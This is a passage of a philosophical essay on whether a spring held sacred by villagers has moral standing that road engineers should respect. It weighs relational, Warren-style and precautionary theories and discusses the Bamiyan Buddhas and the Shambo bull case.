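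The anthropologist Webb Keane's *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025) examines how people draw moral boundaries through practices like these. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong's review, Keane describes hunters who treat their prey as other humans with whom they have an ethical relationship. Practices can also make people doubt whether someone belongs inside the boundary. Keane describes an American nurse who saw infants on life support as unnatural hybrids of human and machine, though the reviewers doubt that many nurses share her view. Keane welcomes the variety and says that ethics "is always part of a way of life".

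Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that people should also ask what is going on in the entity. A culture might thrive by its own standards and still be terrible for the animals, women or minorities within it. They are right that a community's practices don't settle how a cow should be treated, because she may be suffering whatever people think of her. If the spring feels nothing, people can't overlook its suffering, so Keane's approach is easier to defend there. But it still doesn't show the engineers how to weigh the villagers' way of life against the patients'.

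### Who can be part of a "we"

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz bases a general theory of how relationships give moral standing on ideas he finds prominent in sub-Saharan African thought. Coates, in *Sentience, communal relations and moral status*, explains that this relationship combines identity and solidarity. Identity means thinking of oneself and another as a "we" and coordinating with them to help them achieve their goals. Solidarity means caring about the other's good for its own sake and acting to improve it. A good family has both. Colleagues who work well together but don't care how the others fare have only identity, and a donor who helps strangers but feels no common bond with them has only solidarity.

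For Metz, standing depends on whether a being could in principle be part of such a relationship, given its nature, and not on whether it is in one now. Otherwise, Robinson Crusoe would have lost his standing when he was shipwrecked. Typical adult humans have full standing because they can both give and receive such concern. A dog that could only receive it would have partial standing, and a worm would have less, since people find it much harder to identify with worms.

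According to Metz, only sentient beings have moral standing. He says nobody can share a life with a tree or care about its quality of life, because it has none. He accepts that solidarity can include helping something be a good example of its kind, but only if it also has a welfare. Without this condition, he thinks, the theory might give standing to knives, which are good examples of their kind when they are sharp, and even to cancers.

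Coates thinks Metz is wrong to draw the line there. Ordinary people can't feel solidarity with a cancer, and a collector who cares about knives for their own sake still doesn't think of himself and the knives as a "we". Metz's two attitudes therefore exclude both without a requirement of sentience. Coates adds that "friendly", one of Metz's English words for the relationship, misleadingly suggests a partner with feelings. Many African environmental philosophers describe the same relationship as harmonious or communal and extend it to the natural world. The philosopher Kevin Behrens, who surveys their work, would include everything in the web of life, even inanimate things that help sustain organisms.

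Coates also offers evidence that such relationships are possible. Many apparently typical people say they have them, and others could plausibly enter into them by becoming aware of how much humans depend on soil and water. The American environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott argues that learning ecology would have this effect on any psychologically normal person. If so, the spring could have standing without feeling anything. Its good might consist in running clear, and the villagers already speak of themselves and the spring as a "we".

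Coates shows that Metz needs a better argument for his limit, but Coates's own limit is also open to doubt. Some sailors speak of themselves and their ship as "we" and care about the ship for its own sake. If people's reports are strong evidence that they can have communal relationships with rivers, sailors' reports are evidence that they can have them with ships. Coates could exclude ships by requiring membership of the web of life, but that membership would then explain much of what he uses human attitudes to explain. The rain and the soil along the whole route would also be members, so membership could not explain why the engineers should take special care at the spring.

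### Lost, invented and distant kin

If standing comes from relationships, the spring would seem to lose its standing when the last villager died. Metz's theory avoids this result because people could still form a relationship with an abandoned spring, just as they could with Crusoe. But on that theory, the spring also had standing before the villagers arrived, and any similar spring has as much, so the villagers' long history with this one adds nothing to its standing.

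A defender of whakapapa can answer differently. Descent is a fact about the past, so a river would remain the ancestor of a people who had died out. But it would have no living descendants to care for it, and the road authority would have to explain why anyone else should take over the duty.

Relationships might also make standing too easy to create. A road crew could declare the tarmac its cousin and then say that nobody may dig it up. Defenders can reply that kinship takes more than a declaration. The Māori and Rarámuri claims belong to inherited genealogies, stories and practices, and they place considerable demands on those who make them. Metz would add that the crew can't give tarmac a capacity that its nature rules out.

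This deals with the road crew, but people can also change their practices quickly in earnest. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong cite Keane's report that Taiwanese fans of popular culture have redirected traditions meant for carved gods towards dolls, robots and animated characters. These fans may be sincere and make sacrifices for their devotion. Requiring a practice to have a long history would exclude them, but also refugees who had begun to revere a river in their new country, and age by itself doesn't show that a practice is right.

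If a group can create moral standing, it might also be able to take it away, which would be worse. Slaveholders denied that the people they enslaved belonged to the same community, and it would be hard to explain why they were wrong using a theory based only on actual relationships. The safest version of the kinship view is therefore that relationships can add duties but never cancel those that people owe to anyone who can suffer. The villagers may then take on any duties to the spring, but they need a further argument to show that those duties bind a patient who has never heard of it.

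The kinship view has the most difficulty with outsiders such as the engineers, because the spring is not their grandfather. Defenders can reply that strangers and parents share a reason not to kill a child, but strangers have that reason because the child matters whether or not anyone is its parent. Jeff Sebo, in another book that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, uses relationships to justify giving some priority to family or to those one has harmed. For him, relationships help to rank beings that already matter, whereas the villagers use kinship to explain why the spring matters at all.

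Coates could say that the engineers also belong to the web of life and could learn to include the spring in their "we". But that would give them no more reason to spare this spring than any other water on the route. To explain why they should take particular care with it, defenders can appeal to the villagers' relationship with it, using the philosopher Mary Anne Warren's principle of respecting other people's attributions of moral status. Similarly, strangers shouldn't dig up someone else's grandfather. They may owe that partly to the grandfather, who once had wishes about his grave. The spring never had wishes, so the engineers would owe their restraint to the villagers who regard it as kin.

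## Respecting what other people hold sacred

Warren set out that principle, the last of seven, in her book *Moral Status* (1997). It could give the engineers a reason to spare the spring even if they reject everything the villagers believe about it, so it matters how much the principle requires of them and when other considerations outweigh it.

### Why seven principles

Warren examined the properties that philosophers most often propose as the basis of moral standing, such as life, sentience and the ability to act morally. She concluded that standing depends on several factors, none of which is always necessary or sufficient. If only sentience counted, wiping out a plant species would be wrong only if some animal suffered for it, and a theory based on life alone can't explain why a squirrel matters more than a bacterium.

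Her method was reflective equilibrium, which Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on “Full” Moral Status*, describes. Philosophers who use it start from moral judgements that seem clear and look for principles that would make those judgements correct. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise one or the other. Warren's seven principles, which *Uni-criterial vs. Multi-criterial Theories of Moral Status* lists, are roughly these:

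1. **Respect for Life:** People should not kill or harm living things without a good reason.
2. **Anti-Cruelty:** They should not kill sentient beings or make them suffer unless they have no other feasible way to reach an important goal.
3. **Agent's Rights:** All moral agents have full and equal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty.
4. **Human Rights:** Human beings who can feel but can't act as moral agents, such as infants, have the same rights as far as their capacities allow.
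5. **Ecological:** Living things that matter to their ecosystem have a stronger status than their own properties would give them, and people may extend such status to species and habitats.
6. **Interspecific:** Nonhuman members of a community that includes humans, such as pets, also have a stronger status than their own properties would give them.
7. **Transitivity of Respect:** Within the limits of the other six, and as far as is feasible and morally permissible, "moral agents should respect one another's attributions of moral status".

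The first four do not cover a spring. The fifth might if rare snails lived in the spring, but it would protect an unvisited spring with the same snails equally well. The villagers could appeal to the sixth, since they treat the spring as a member of the village, but the engineers would again ask whether water can belong to a community, so the villagers are left with the seventh.

The seventh principle gives way to the other six, but it also limits what the second, the Anti-Cruelty Principle, allows. That principle permits killing a sentient animal only for a goal consistent with principles three to seven. Respect for believers can therefore count against killing a sacred cow, although it can't override anyone's basic rights.

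The philosopher Mary Warnock reviewed the book for Times Higher Education. She agreed that several criteria fit how most people feel, but she found the argument hesitant because Warren never states clearly where she starts. Sometimes Warren seems to begin with what people value, and sometimes she worries that this favours humans too much. The complaint is especially serious for the seventh principle. If Warren is only describing what people value, she can't tell anyone that their attribution is mistaken. If she is prescribing, she has to explain why other people's attributions should count. Warren could reply that reflective equilibrium begins with existing judgements but need not end with them. She also gives a separate argument for the seventh principle.

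### A fair hearing and its limits

Warren argues that people find it difficult to respect one another without also respecting, to some degree, the things to which others give a strong moral status. She calls respect transitive in this sense. A woman can respect her brother without respecting the swindler he admires, so respect isn't strictly transitive. But if she sneered at their father's grave because she thought graves were only soil, her brother could fairly complain that she was not respecting him either.

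Warren explains that the principle requires people to give "a fair hearing" to others' reasons for giving something a stronger or weaker moral status than they would themselves. They need not accept others' views of its status without good reason, and may reject any that are irrational, cruel or disrespectful of life, that conflict with the rights of human or nonhuman beings, or that damage social or ecological communities.

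The principle's wording implies more than a hearing. The engineers could listen fairly to the villagers and then build exactly what they had planned. Warren's argument supports a stronger requirement, because the brother would hardly feel respected if his sister heard him out and then drove over the grave to save a minute. On the better reading, the engineers should change their plans for the villagers' sake unless they have a good enough reason not to, and listening to them is how the engineers find out what is at stake.

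How much the principle protects also depends on what "irrational" means. If the word covers any belief without evidence that would persuade an outsider, the engineers can reject the villagers' view at once, and the principle protects very little that people hold sacred. The principle is more useful if the word covers only beliefs that contradict themselves or that people hold despite clearly knowing otherwise, a definition that would not rule out the villagers' belief.

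Feasibility excludes demands that nobody could meet. If the villagers held all the county's groundwater sacred, the authority could not build anywhere. Moral permissibility excludes respect that would wrong somebody else. If the spring's guardians required a yearly human sacrifice, the third principle would rule out both the sacrifice and the imprisonment of its intended victims.

The hospital is a harder case. The patients have a right to life, but few people think this right entitles everyone to the fastest possible road. If it did, protecting a sacred place could never justify a slower one. So the engineers can't reject the villagers' claim just by mentioning patients. They have to estimate how many lives the shorter route would save and what another route, or a second ambulance, would cost.

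The principle also applies to people who think a thing has less standing than others believe. A slaveholder might demand respect for his view that the people he enslaves have no moral standing. Lovering makes a similar objection to a different part of Warren's theory, her claim that normal adults and some others have "full" moral status, which no further qualities can raise. Warren defends this claim partly on the practical ground that few people could live well without the rights that full status brings. Lovering replies that a racist who wanted white people to flourish could use the same form of argument to give full status only to them.

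Lovering suggests she could reply that principles based on what beings are like in themselves take priority over practical aims, so the racist's policy would fail because people of all races are moral agents. The seventh principle already includes this protection, since it applies only within the limits of the other six. The slaveholder's view violates the third principle, and a man who regards his dog as a tool to use however he likes violates the second. But this protects only beings that the first six principles already cover, so it would not protect a statue.

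### A duty to the spring or to the villagers

According to Lovering, Warren defines an entity with moral status as one towards which moral agents have, or can have, obligations. Moral agents must give weight to its needs, interests or well-being, and not merely because doing so benefits themselves or other people. *The Moral Status of Beings who are not Persons* (Wetlesen, 1999) treats these obligations as direct duties, unlike the indirect duty not to damage someone's property.

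The spring looks more like the property. Warren's argument begins with respect for people, and the spring has a claim only because they revere it. Lovering's objection to her practical arguments is that if a thing has moral status only when its needs matter in their own right, she can't also grant it status merely because doing so is good for humans. The same conflict arises if she grants it status merely because humans care about it.

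Warren could answer that people can owe a duty to one party because of another. A man who promises a dying friend to look after her dog has a reason that comes from the friend, but if he forgets to feed the dog, he fails the dog too. He can fail the dog because it can go hungry. If the spring has no needs, the villagers' reverence can't give the engineers any needs to weigh. The seventh principle is therefore a good argument for giving the spring moral consideration, but under Warren's own definition it can't give the spring moral standing.

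Wetlesen also holds that anyone who treats two cases differently must point to a relevant difference between them. Two springs might have the same flow, chemistry and wildlife, though only one is sacred to anybody. If standing depends on what a thing is like in itself, the springs have the same standing. An indirect duty easily explains why the engineers should still treat them differently, since only concreting over the sacred one would wrong people.

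An indirect duty can apply even when nobody would find out. Suppose the villagers also revere a flooded cave behind the spring that none of them can reach, and the engineers could fill it with concrete without changing anything above ground. People can wrong others who never find out, for example by reading their private letters. The engineers would know the villagers would forbid filling the cave, and doing it secretly wouldn't make it more respectful. If respect means taking people's attributions seriously when deciding what to do, the principle still applies to the engineers.

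### Other grounds for the same restraint

The authority might also leave the spring alone because burying it could cause the villagers serious distress. This reason requires no view about sacredness, but it gives the most protection to whoever would be most upset. A village that took such losses calmly would get less consideration than one that didn't, even if the spring mattered just as much to both.

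Religious freedom protects both beliefs and practices, such as bringing offerings. In Britain, courts apply Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the state to restrict religious practice only for certain purposes, including public safety, health and the rights of others. Cumper and Lewis report in *‘Public Reason’, Judicial Deference and the Right to Freedom of Religion* that judges ask whether a belief is sincere but refuse to assess how closely it matches what others of the same religion believe. A devout villager could therefore make a claim even if her neighbours thought she had misunderstood their tradition. A neighbour who had lost his faith but loved the spring because his mother used to take him there would have a weaker claim to religious freedom, though Warren's principle would still cover him.

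The villagers may also have the authority to decide what happens in their own places, just as a household can refuse to let a stranger park on its garden without proving that the garden is sacred. Outsiders can respect this authority without judging anyone's beliefs, but doing so can also harm the believers' interests. If most villagers voted for the road, respecting their authority would support building it, while religious freedom might still protect the few who wanted to worship there.

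| Ground for restraint | If no believer ever finds out | If believers disagree | If no believers are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for people's attributions | Still gives a reason | All sides deserve a hearing, but no rule decides between them | Gives only whatever reason there is to respect the dead |
| Avoiding distress | Gives no reason, apart from the risk of discovery | Depends on who would suffer and how much | Gives no reason |
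| Religious freedom | Gives a reason only if the damage interferes with religious practice | Protects each sincere believer, including a minority | Gives no reason |
| A people's authority over its places | Still gives a reason, because nobody asked them | Their own way of making decisions settles it | Passes to their successors, if there are any |

### The Bamiyan Buddhas

In March 2001 the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, blew up two enormous Buddhas carved into the cliffs at Bamiyan in about the sixth century. The Taliban regarded them as idols. One of their envoys gave a different reason: a foreign expert had offered money to repair the statues but refused to let it be spent on feeding hungry children. Other reports suggested that religious leaders had debated for months before deciding that the statues were idolatrous.

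On Warren's principles, a hungry child matters far more than a statue, but blowing up the statues didn't feed anyone. A foreign museum had reportedly offered to buy them, and the Taliban could have spent that money on food. The charge of idolatry is harder to answer. A statue isn't alive, so the first six principles don't decide the matter, and the seventh seems to require everyone to respect the Taliban's low opinion of the Buddhas as well as other people's high one.

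Siding with the majority would protect the statues, because far more people wanted to keep them than to destroy them. But it would be a bad general rule for sacred places, since the people who revere a place are often fewer than the people who want to build on it. The villagers, for example, would be outnumbered by the people using any busy road.

Leaving a thing alone usually respects both the view that it has moral status and the view that it doesn't, because someone who denies its status claims at most that people may destroy it, not that they must. The Taliban could have gone on regarding the Buddhas as worthless stone and left them standing, or covered them so that nobody had to see them. Destroying them respected only the Taliban's view, since the Buddhists who revered the statues had no comparable way to keep what mattered to them once the statues were rubble.

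This answer depends on the Taliban having had no religious duty to destroy idols. If they believed they had one, covering the statues would not have satisfied it, and their claim would have been about religious freedom. Religious freedom doesn't ordinarily entitle people to destroy what others worship, but Afghanistan had had hardly any Buddhists for centuries. The destruction caused real distress, mostly abroad, but didn't end anyone's daily worship at Bamiyan. The authority ground could support either side, depending on whether authority over the cliffs belonged to the regime or to the people of the valley. Warren's principle explains better than the other grounds why Buddhists in Japan or Thailand had a complaint, but it explains less well how much weight that complaint should have carried.

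### Shambo

Shambo was a Friesian bull at Skanda Vale, a temple in Carmarthenshire, west Wales. In April 2007 he tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes bovine tuberculosis, and the Welsh government ordered his slaughter. The Community of the Many Names of God, which kept him, believed that all life was sacred and that every animal had a spark of divinity. Cumper and Lewis recount that all parties accepted that the community would regard his slaughter as comparable to killing a human being.

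The community wanted to keep Shambo apart from other cattle instead of having him slaughtered. Milmo (2007) reported in *Shambo the bull wins legal fight for life* that he had already spent three months alone in a pen behind the temple. According to WWRN's *'Sacred' bullock Shambo is saved*, his lawyers argued that the government could not apply a policy designed for farm animals to an animal of such religious importance. The government's lawyer answered that the disease could spread to other animals, including wildlife, and to people. Farmers also had an interest, because they had lost thousands of cattle to the same policy.

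According to AustLII's *Animals, Religion and Cultural Practices*, the government wanted to slaughter Shambo to remove any risk that he would infect others and to allow a post-mortem examination that would help it manage the disease in the rest of the temple's herd. It mentioned Shambo's own welfare only briefly, arguing that a slow death from tuberculosis would be worse for him than slaughter.

The High Court ruled for the community on 16 July. The judge had no doubt that slaughter would interfere with the community's religious freedom, so the government had to show that this was proportionate. He asked whether the aim was important enough to justify limiting a basic right, whether the measure served that aim, and whether it restricted the right no more than necessary. He found that the government had not properly identified its public-interest objective or given it appropriate weight. The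 objective mattered because secure isolation might have stopped Shambo from infecting other animals but would not have allowed a post-mortem. The court cancelled the slaughter decisions, but *Suryananda, Regina (on the Application of) v The Welsh Ministers* notes the judge's warning that a properly reached decision might be the same. One member of the Farmers' Union of Wales called the ruling "ludicrous", according to The Cattle Site's *Shambo gets reprieve after High Court ruling* (2007).

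A week later the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. Gau and Arlow (2007) explain in *R (on the application of Swami Surayanda) v The Welsh Ministers* that the court considered the spread of the disease in south-west Wales, the lack of any treatment and the importance of farming to the economy. It rejected isolation because surveillance and slaughter had worked elsewhere in the European Union, because only a post-mortem could confirm the infection, and because it was difficult to isolate an animal without any risk of contamination. The judges preferred the scientific evidence of the government's vets. Lord Justice Pill accepted that the slaughter would be "a very grave and serious interference with their religious rights" (quoted in a news report preserved by News Sniffer), but he held that it was justified.

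Officials and police took Shambo away on 26 July, and vets later found lesions typical of tuberculosis. In August the government slaughtered two more of the temple's animals that had tested positive. According to the temple, neither had the disease. These findings don't show whether the decisions were right, because the government had to make them without knowing what the vets would find.

Cumper and Lewis object to how much judges defer to governments in cases like Shambo's, though they don't claim that the Court of Appeal reached the wrong result. They object because the same deference could decide a case in which the government's reasons were weak. They trace the habit partly to the idea that judges should rely only on reasons that people of any faith, or none, can assess. A court could therefore consider how much Shambo meant to the monks, but not whether he had a spark of divinity. Warren's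 seventh principle has the same limit, because it requires outsiders to respect an attribution of moral status but not to believe it.

The limit also explains why respect alone could not save Shambo. The monks asked whether the government would kill a member of someone's family who might have tuberculosis. It plainly would not, so anyone who fully accepted their view of Shambo would have had to spare him almost regardless of the consequences. On Warren's account, the monks' reverence adds to the protection a sentient animal already has, and the case then depends on whether the government had another feasible way to control the disease. The Court of Appeal thought it did not. But if the post-mortem mattered mainly for managing the temple's own herd, isolating the whole herd might have been enough, provided someone could have done it safely.

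It is less clear whether the monks received a fair hearing. Lord Justice Thomas held that the minister did not need to look further into what the slaughter would mean to them, because she had assumed that it would be serious and grave. This was generous in one way, since she gave their loss close to its full weight without making them prove it. But a hearing can also reveal which outcomes people would accept. On the day officials came for Shambo, a cow sanctuary in India wrote to offer him a home. The government might well have refused to let an infected bull travel, but the offer came too late to find out.

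## Choosing how to act when the claim cannot be settled

Respect for the villagers gives the engineers a reason to spare the spring. They must still decide how to weigh that reason against the longer drive to the hospital, and whether to allow for the small chance that the villagers are right about the being. The authority can't wait for proof either way, because not building the road is also a choice, and it leaves patients worse off. Philosophers have proposed rules for such decisions, mostly with crabs, insects and unresponsive patients in mind.

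### Two conditions for a sentience candidate

*The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) begins with Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill at 26 with inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, through a keyboard, she said she had been terrified when staff suctioned her mouth and had held her breath to escape the pain. Birch concludes that people should never treat a being that could realistically be sentient as if it felt nothing.

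He asks for precautions only for sentience candidates, not for everything that people can imagine having feelings. For something to qualify, there must be evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that "it would be irresponsible to ignore", and enough evidence to identify what threatens its welfare and to design and assess precautions. Crabs meet both conditions. Hermit crabs weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would have to abandon, which suggests they may be sentient. Being boiled alive threatens crabs' welfare, and cooks can stun them first.

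A river fails the first condition. Birch sets out a range of theories of sentience with enough evidence behind them to guide policy. The most restrictive confines sentience to primates. The most generous allows it in any animal with a midbrain or a structure with a similar function, such as the central complex in the insect brain, and a river has neither. Birch adds that being unable to rule sentience out is too weak a test, because scientists understand sentience so poorly that everything would pass.

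Even if new evidence made a river's sentience a serious possibility, the river would probably fail the second condition. Ecologists can say which pollutants kill the fish, but those pollutants may not hurt the river. If the elders said that the river hates iron, the engineers could dig with wooden tools, but they could find out whether this had helped only by asking the elders again. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong read the second condition as a practical one, so failing it is not evidence against sentience. A river with a 30% chance of being sentient would still fail if nobody had any idea how to treat it better.

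Birch also classes some things as investigation priorities, meaning that human activity affects them and further research could plausibly show them to be candidates. Spiders and insect larvae are examples. In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), a later summary of the book, Birch proposes that people ask whether a system is a candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. The spring is neither, because nobody can describe a study that would change its classification.

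### What counts as reasonable disagreement

This result does not depend on dismissing religion. Birch's "zone of reasonable disagreement" covers views that respond to evidence and argument, including many he rejects. He places the ethics of the Abrahamic and Indian religions inside it. In a footnote, he adds several traditions he does not examine, including Shintō and Muism (Korean shamanism), which both honour the spirits of particular places.

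He looks for policies that people inside the zone can accept for different reasons. Jains and Western animal lovers can both refuse meat, though the Jains' reasons involve a cycle of rebirth that most of the others don't believe in. Similarly, the villagers and the engineers might agree on a bridge because the villagers care about the being and the engineers care about the villagers.

Careful versions of panpsychism also fall within the zone. They hold that fundamental particles have some very simple ingredient of experience, but they don't require anyone to believe that a rock can be in pain. Birch considers it unreasonable to ascribe pleasure and pain to rocks, because these feelings show signs of a long evolution that ties them to the needs of living organisms. The same objection applies to ascribing them to spring water.

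He treats biopsychism, the view that all living things are sentient, as a reasonable but highly speculative hypothesis that should not guide policy for now. Organ donation best illustrates his reason. Doctors may remove organs from a donor whose brain is dead while many of the body's other cells are still alive. If courts had to allow that living tissue might feel without a brain, they might have to stop operations that save many lives.

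Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that he can draw this line so confidently. Some scientists defend the sentience of plants, and they do not see why those arguments are speculation while arguments about the midbrain are credible evidence. They suggest that he could count experts instead. A species might qualify if more than a fifth of academics in the relevant fields gave it more than a one-in-five chance of being sentient. A river would presumably fail this test among biologists, but the elders could object that biologists are the wrong experts to ask.

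Their other complaint matters more to the villagers. Birch builds his principles around suffering because every reasonable outlook opposes causing it gratuitously. This sidelines religious commandments and particular cultural traditions, even though he accepts that they are reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong propose that people should also avoid gratuitously violating the principles of any ethical view inside the zone of reasonable disagreement. Birch already does something similar for human embryos, where he accepts the sanctity of human life, sentient or not, as a reasonable consideration.

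Under this amendment, the villagers could argue that burying a sacred place or an ancestor violates a reasonable ethical outlook, without having to show that the spring feels anything. The engineers would then need a good enough reason to go ahead. But the patients' families have a reasonable outlook too, and the amendment doesn't settle how much weight the villagers' claim should get.

### Sebo's chance of mattering

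Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) would extend moral consideration to far more beings. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe the book, Sebo argues for considering beings that have a non-negligible chance of mattering, and he takes seriously the possibility that even microbes matter. One of his chapters is titled "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do". He describes two ways to act on this and stays neutral between them. People could multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability (the expected weight view) or treat a harm that might occur as one that will (the precautionary view).

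Both views need some limit below which a chance is negligible. Suppose the engineers set it at 1 in 1,000. An engineer who first put the spring's chance at 1 in 2,000 would reach that limit if the villagers' belief doubled the odds. One who started at 1 in a million would need the belief to multiply the odds about a thousandfold, which is far too much to expect from a single community if people readily come to believe in spirits whether or not spirits exist. Cultural belief could therefore raise a river's chance above the limit only for someone who already placed it just below.

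The limit applies to the whole claim about this spring, not just to the existence of spirits. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that spirits exist, and the same chance at each further step (that one lives here, that it can feel, and that the road would hurt it), the chance that all four are true is 1 in 10,000.

On Sebo's expected weight view, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a being will suffer a harm counts for a thousandth of that harm, so clearing the limit changes little. On his precautionary view, a being that clears the limit goes from counting for nothing to counting as much as one that will certainly suffer. A slight change in an engineer's opinion of local testimony could then close a road to a hospital, which is a good reason to weight by probability at the spring. Sebo himself doesn't fully follow the precautionary view, since he thinks he may often neglect the risks to the microbes on and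 in his body. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find the basis for this exception unclear.

### The price of a detour

A choice is precautionary in the strict sense when it accepts a worse result on average in order to avoid the worst outcome. People often also use the word for choices that expected value alone would justify. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong illustrate the difference with two examples. Someone who gives up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 avoids an expected loss of 10 (0.01 × 1,000), so the choice takes no special caution. Someone who gives up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 avoids an expected loss of only 5, so this choice is precautionary.

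The same method applies to the spring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detour would mean a loss of 5 units, including the patients' longer journeys, and that there is a 0.1% chance that building over the spring would do some being 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit, so the being alone does not justify the detour. It would do so only if the chance were above 0.5% or the possible harm were above 5,000 units. Strict caution might not justify the detour either. The person in the second example paid twice the expected loss, and someone equally cautious would accept a loss of only 2 units to protect the being. To justify the detour, the engineers would have to be willing to accept a loss five times the expected harm.

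Now add the villagers, who would certainly suffer 8 units of harm if the authority buried their spring:

| What the engineers count | Expected harm of building over the spring | Cost of the detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The possible being | 1 | 5 | Build over the spring |
| The villagers | 8 | 5 | Take the detour |
| Both | 9 | 5 | Take the detour |
| Both, with a more expensive detour | 9 | 8.5 | Take the detour |
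| Both, after a settlement cuts the villagers' loss to 2 | 3 | 5 | Build over the spring |

The villagers' loss determines the choice of route. An engineer who is certain that the spring is empty counts a loss of 8 units instead of 9 and chooses the same route. The possible being changes the decision only if the loss from the detour is between 8 and 9 units. After a settlement with the villagers, only the possible being's 1 unit remains, which is too little to stop the road.

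The engineers would treat a claim about sacred value the same way as the claim about a mind. If they thought there was a 10% chance that the spring had worth of its own, and that burying it would in that case be a loss of 20 units, the expected loss would be 2 units. Adding the 1 unit for the being brings the total to 3, which is still less than the cost of the detour. If kinship creates obligations only for the villagers, it adds nothing more, because their loss already includes it. Engineers who doubt a claim about the spring have to discount it heavily, but they can be nearly certain of what the villagers would lose.

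The answer depends on the numbers. Someone who put the chance of harm to the being at 1% would count 10 units on its behalf and take the detour even if no villagers were left. If the longer drive would lead to several deaths a year, 5 units is probably far too low a weight for it, and neither the being nor the villagers might justify the detour.

### Vast harms and rival beings

A well-known weakness of weighting by probability is that a claimant can make up for a tiny chance by describing an enormous harm, without offering any better evidence. Sebo calls one version of this "Pascal's bugging", in which microbes are very unlikely to be sentient but are so numerous that their expected interests could outweigh everyone else's. At the spring, someone might say that the being can suffer a trillion units of harm. If the engineers accept even a one in a billion chance of this, the expected harm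 is 1,000 units, which far outweighs both the villagers' interests and the detour.

The rival being in the hillside might suffer just as much if the road were not built. With harms this large, the two possibilities cancel only if the engineers have almost exactly as much reason to believe in one being as in the other. If the being in the spring has a 1 in a billion chance of existing and the one in the hillside has a 0.9 in a billion chance, 100 units remain in favour of the spring. The villagers' testimony might easily make that much difference to the chances.

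The precautionary view handles rival beings worse. The engineers would have to assume that both harms will occur, so they would have decisive reasons both to build the road and not to build it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar point about a victim who might die now or might feel pain later, since nobody can consistently assume that both will happen.

If the engineers ignored every chance below some limit, the risks would add up over repeated decisions. An authority that ignored a 1 in 10,000 risk at each of 10,000 springs should expect to harm one being. Birch instead asks for positive evidence, so nobody can get a claim considered just by saying that more is at stake. He warns that very improbable theories are so numerous, and their implications so varied, that considering them all would derail the discussion. His rule would leave a real being unprotected if there were no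 evidence of it. That seems acceptable at the spring, because people could not reliably protect such a being anyway.

Rival claims cancel out less completely when each has believers. Suppose a second village reveres the being in the hillside and wants the road built for that being's sake. The claims made for the two supposed beings might cancel out, but each village would still suffer a real loss if the authority ignored it. The authority could reduce both losses, perhaps by building the road through the hillside and carrying it past the spring on a bridge. Competition between sacred claims therefore weakens the argument from a hidden mind much more than the argument from respect.

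### Which mistake costs more

Birch argues that wrongly denying a being's sentience tends to cause it terrible harm. Wrongly attributing sentience may waste time and money and lead people to neglect other cases, but he thinks this damage is often much less serious and easier to control. If this were true of springs, the engineers should lean towards the villagers' view of the being even when the evidence was poor.

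Bainbridge's case supports him, though Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that ordinary expected value explains it equally well, since even a small chance of such suffering outweighs the drawbacks of sedation. They also question the general claim. Knowing which mistake tends to be worse requires knowing how often each occurs and how much harm it does, and that depends on the science in dispute. They imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or a neighbour. Someone who worries mainly about the ants and someone who worries mainly about the neighbour can both claim to be acting cautiously.

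Bainbridge's case differs from the spring's in three ways: she belonged to a species whose members normally feel, the staff could have known what was likely to hurt her, and relief would have required little sacrifice. If the detour delayed ambulances enough to cause two deaths a year, wrongly attributing a mind to the spring would kill people who could certainly suffer, which is a much more serious mistake than giving an unconscious patient a sedative she doesn't need.

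Birch's remark about control is more useful to the authority. If it takes the detour, it can still build the shorter road later, but if it buries the spring, it may never be able to restore it. This is a reason to wait when waiting will bring new information. New information about the being is unlikely, but a few months of talks could reveal what the villagers would accept and whether a second ambulance station would serve patients as well as the road would. Deaths in the meantime can't be undone either, so the authority has reason to allow time for those talks but not to wait decades for proof of the being.

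### Mill and the cost of offence

The villagers' 8 units settled the worked example, so it matters what the engineers may count toward them. John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. He saw that this rule would protect very little if believers could count other people's conduct as a harm. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong explain, Catholics could then say that non-Catholic worship of God harmed them and demand that the state stop it.

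Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong interpret Mill as relying on a form of precaution that rivals Birch's. On their reading, Mill would treat freedom as the default and require anyone who wants to restrict it to show enough reason to expect harm. Birch places the burden on people whose actions risk harming something that might be sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason always to put one kind of caution before the other.

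Adding up harms makes the problem that worried Mill worse. Imagine a chapel with 100 worshippers, each of whom would lose 5 units if the state closed it, and a million outsiders who each feel 0.001 units of disgust at its existence. Closing the chapel would cause 500 units of loss and relieve 1,000 units of disgust, so the total favours persecution. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody should have counted the disgust as a reason for using force. The authority therefore has to decide which losses count before it adds them.

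Most of the villagers' loss should pass this test. They object to a public body destroying the place where they worship, not to what drivers believe or how other people worship. Sparing it would delay drivers and cost taxpayers money, but it would not stop anyone from living as they choose.

Mill's objection would be more serious if the spring lay on a farmer's land and the villagers asked the state to forbid him to water his cattle there, because that would restrict his liberty. If their only ground was that the cattle insulted their ancestor, the harm would be as speculative as the one Mill's Catholics might allege. But if the cattle fouled water that the villagers drank during their ceremonies, the villagers would have an ordinary complaint that the farmer could recognise without sharing their beliefs. The road authority should make the same distinction and disregard any distress the villagers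 feel merely because the drivers think the spring is only water.

### Proportionality and citizens' panels

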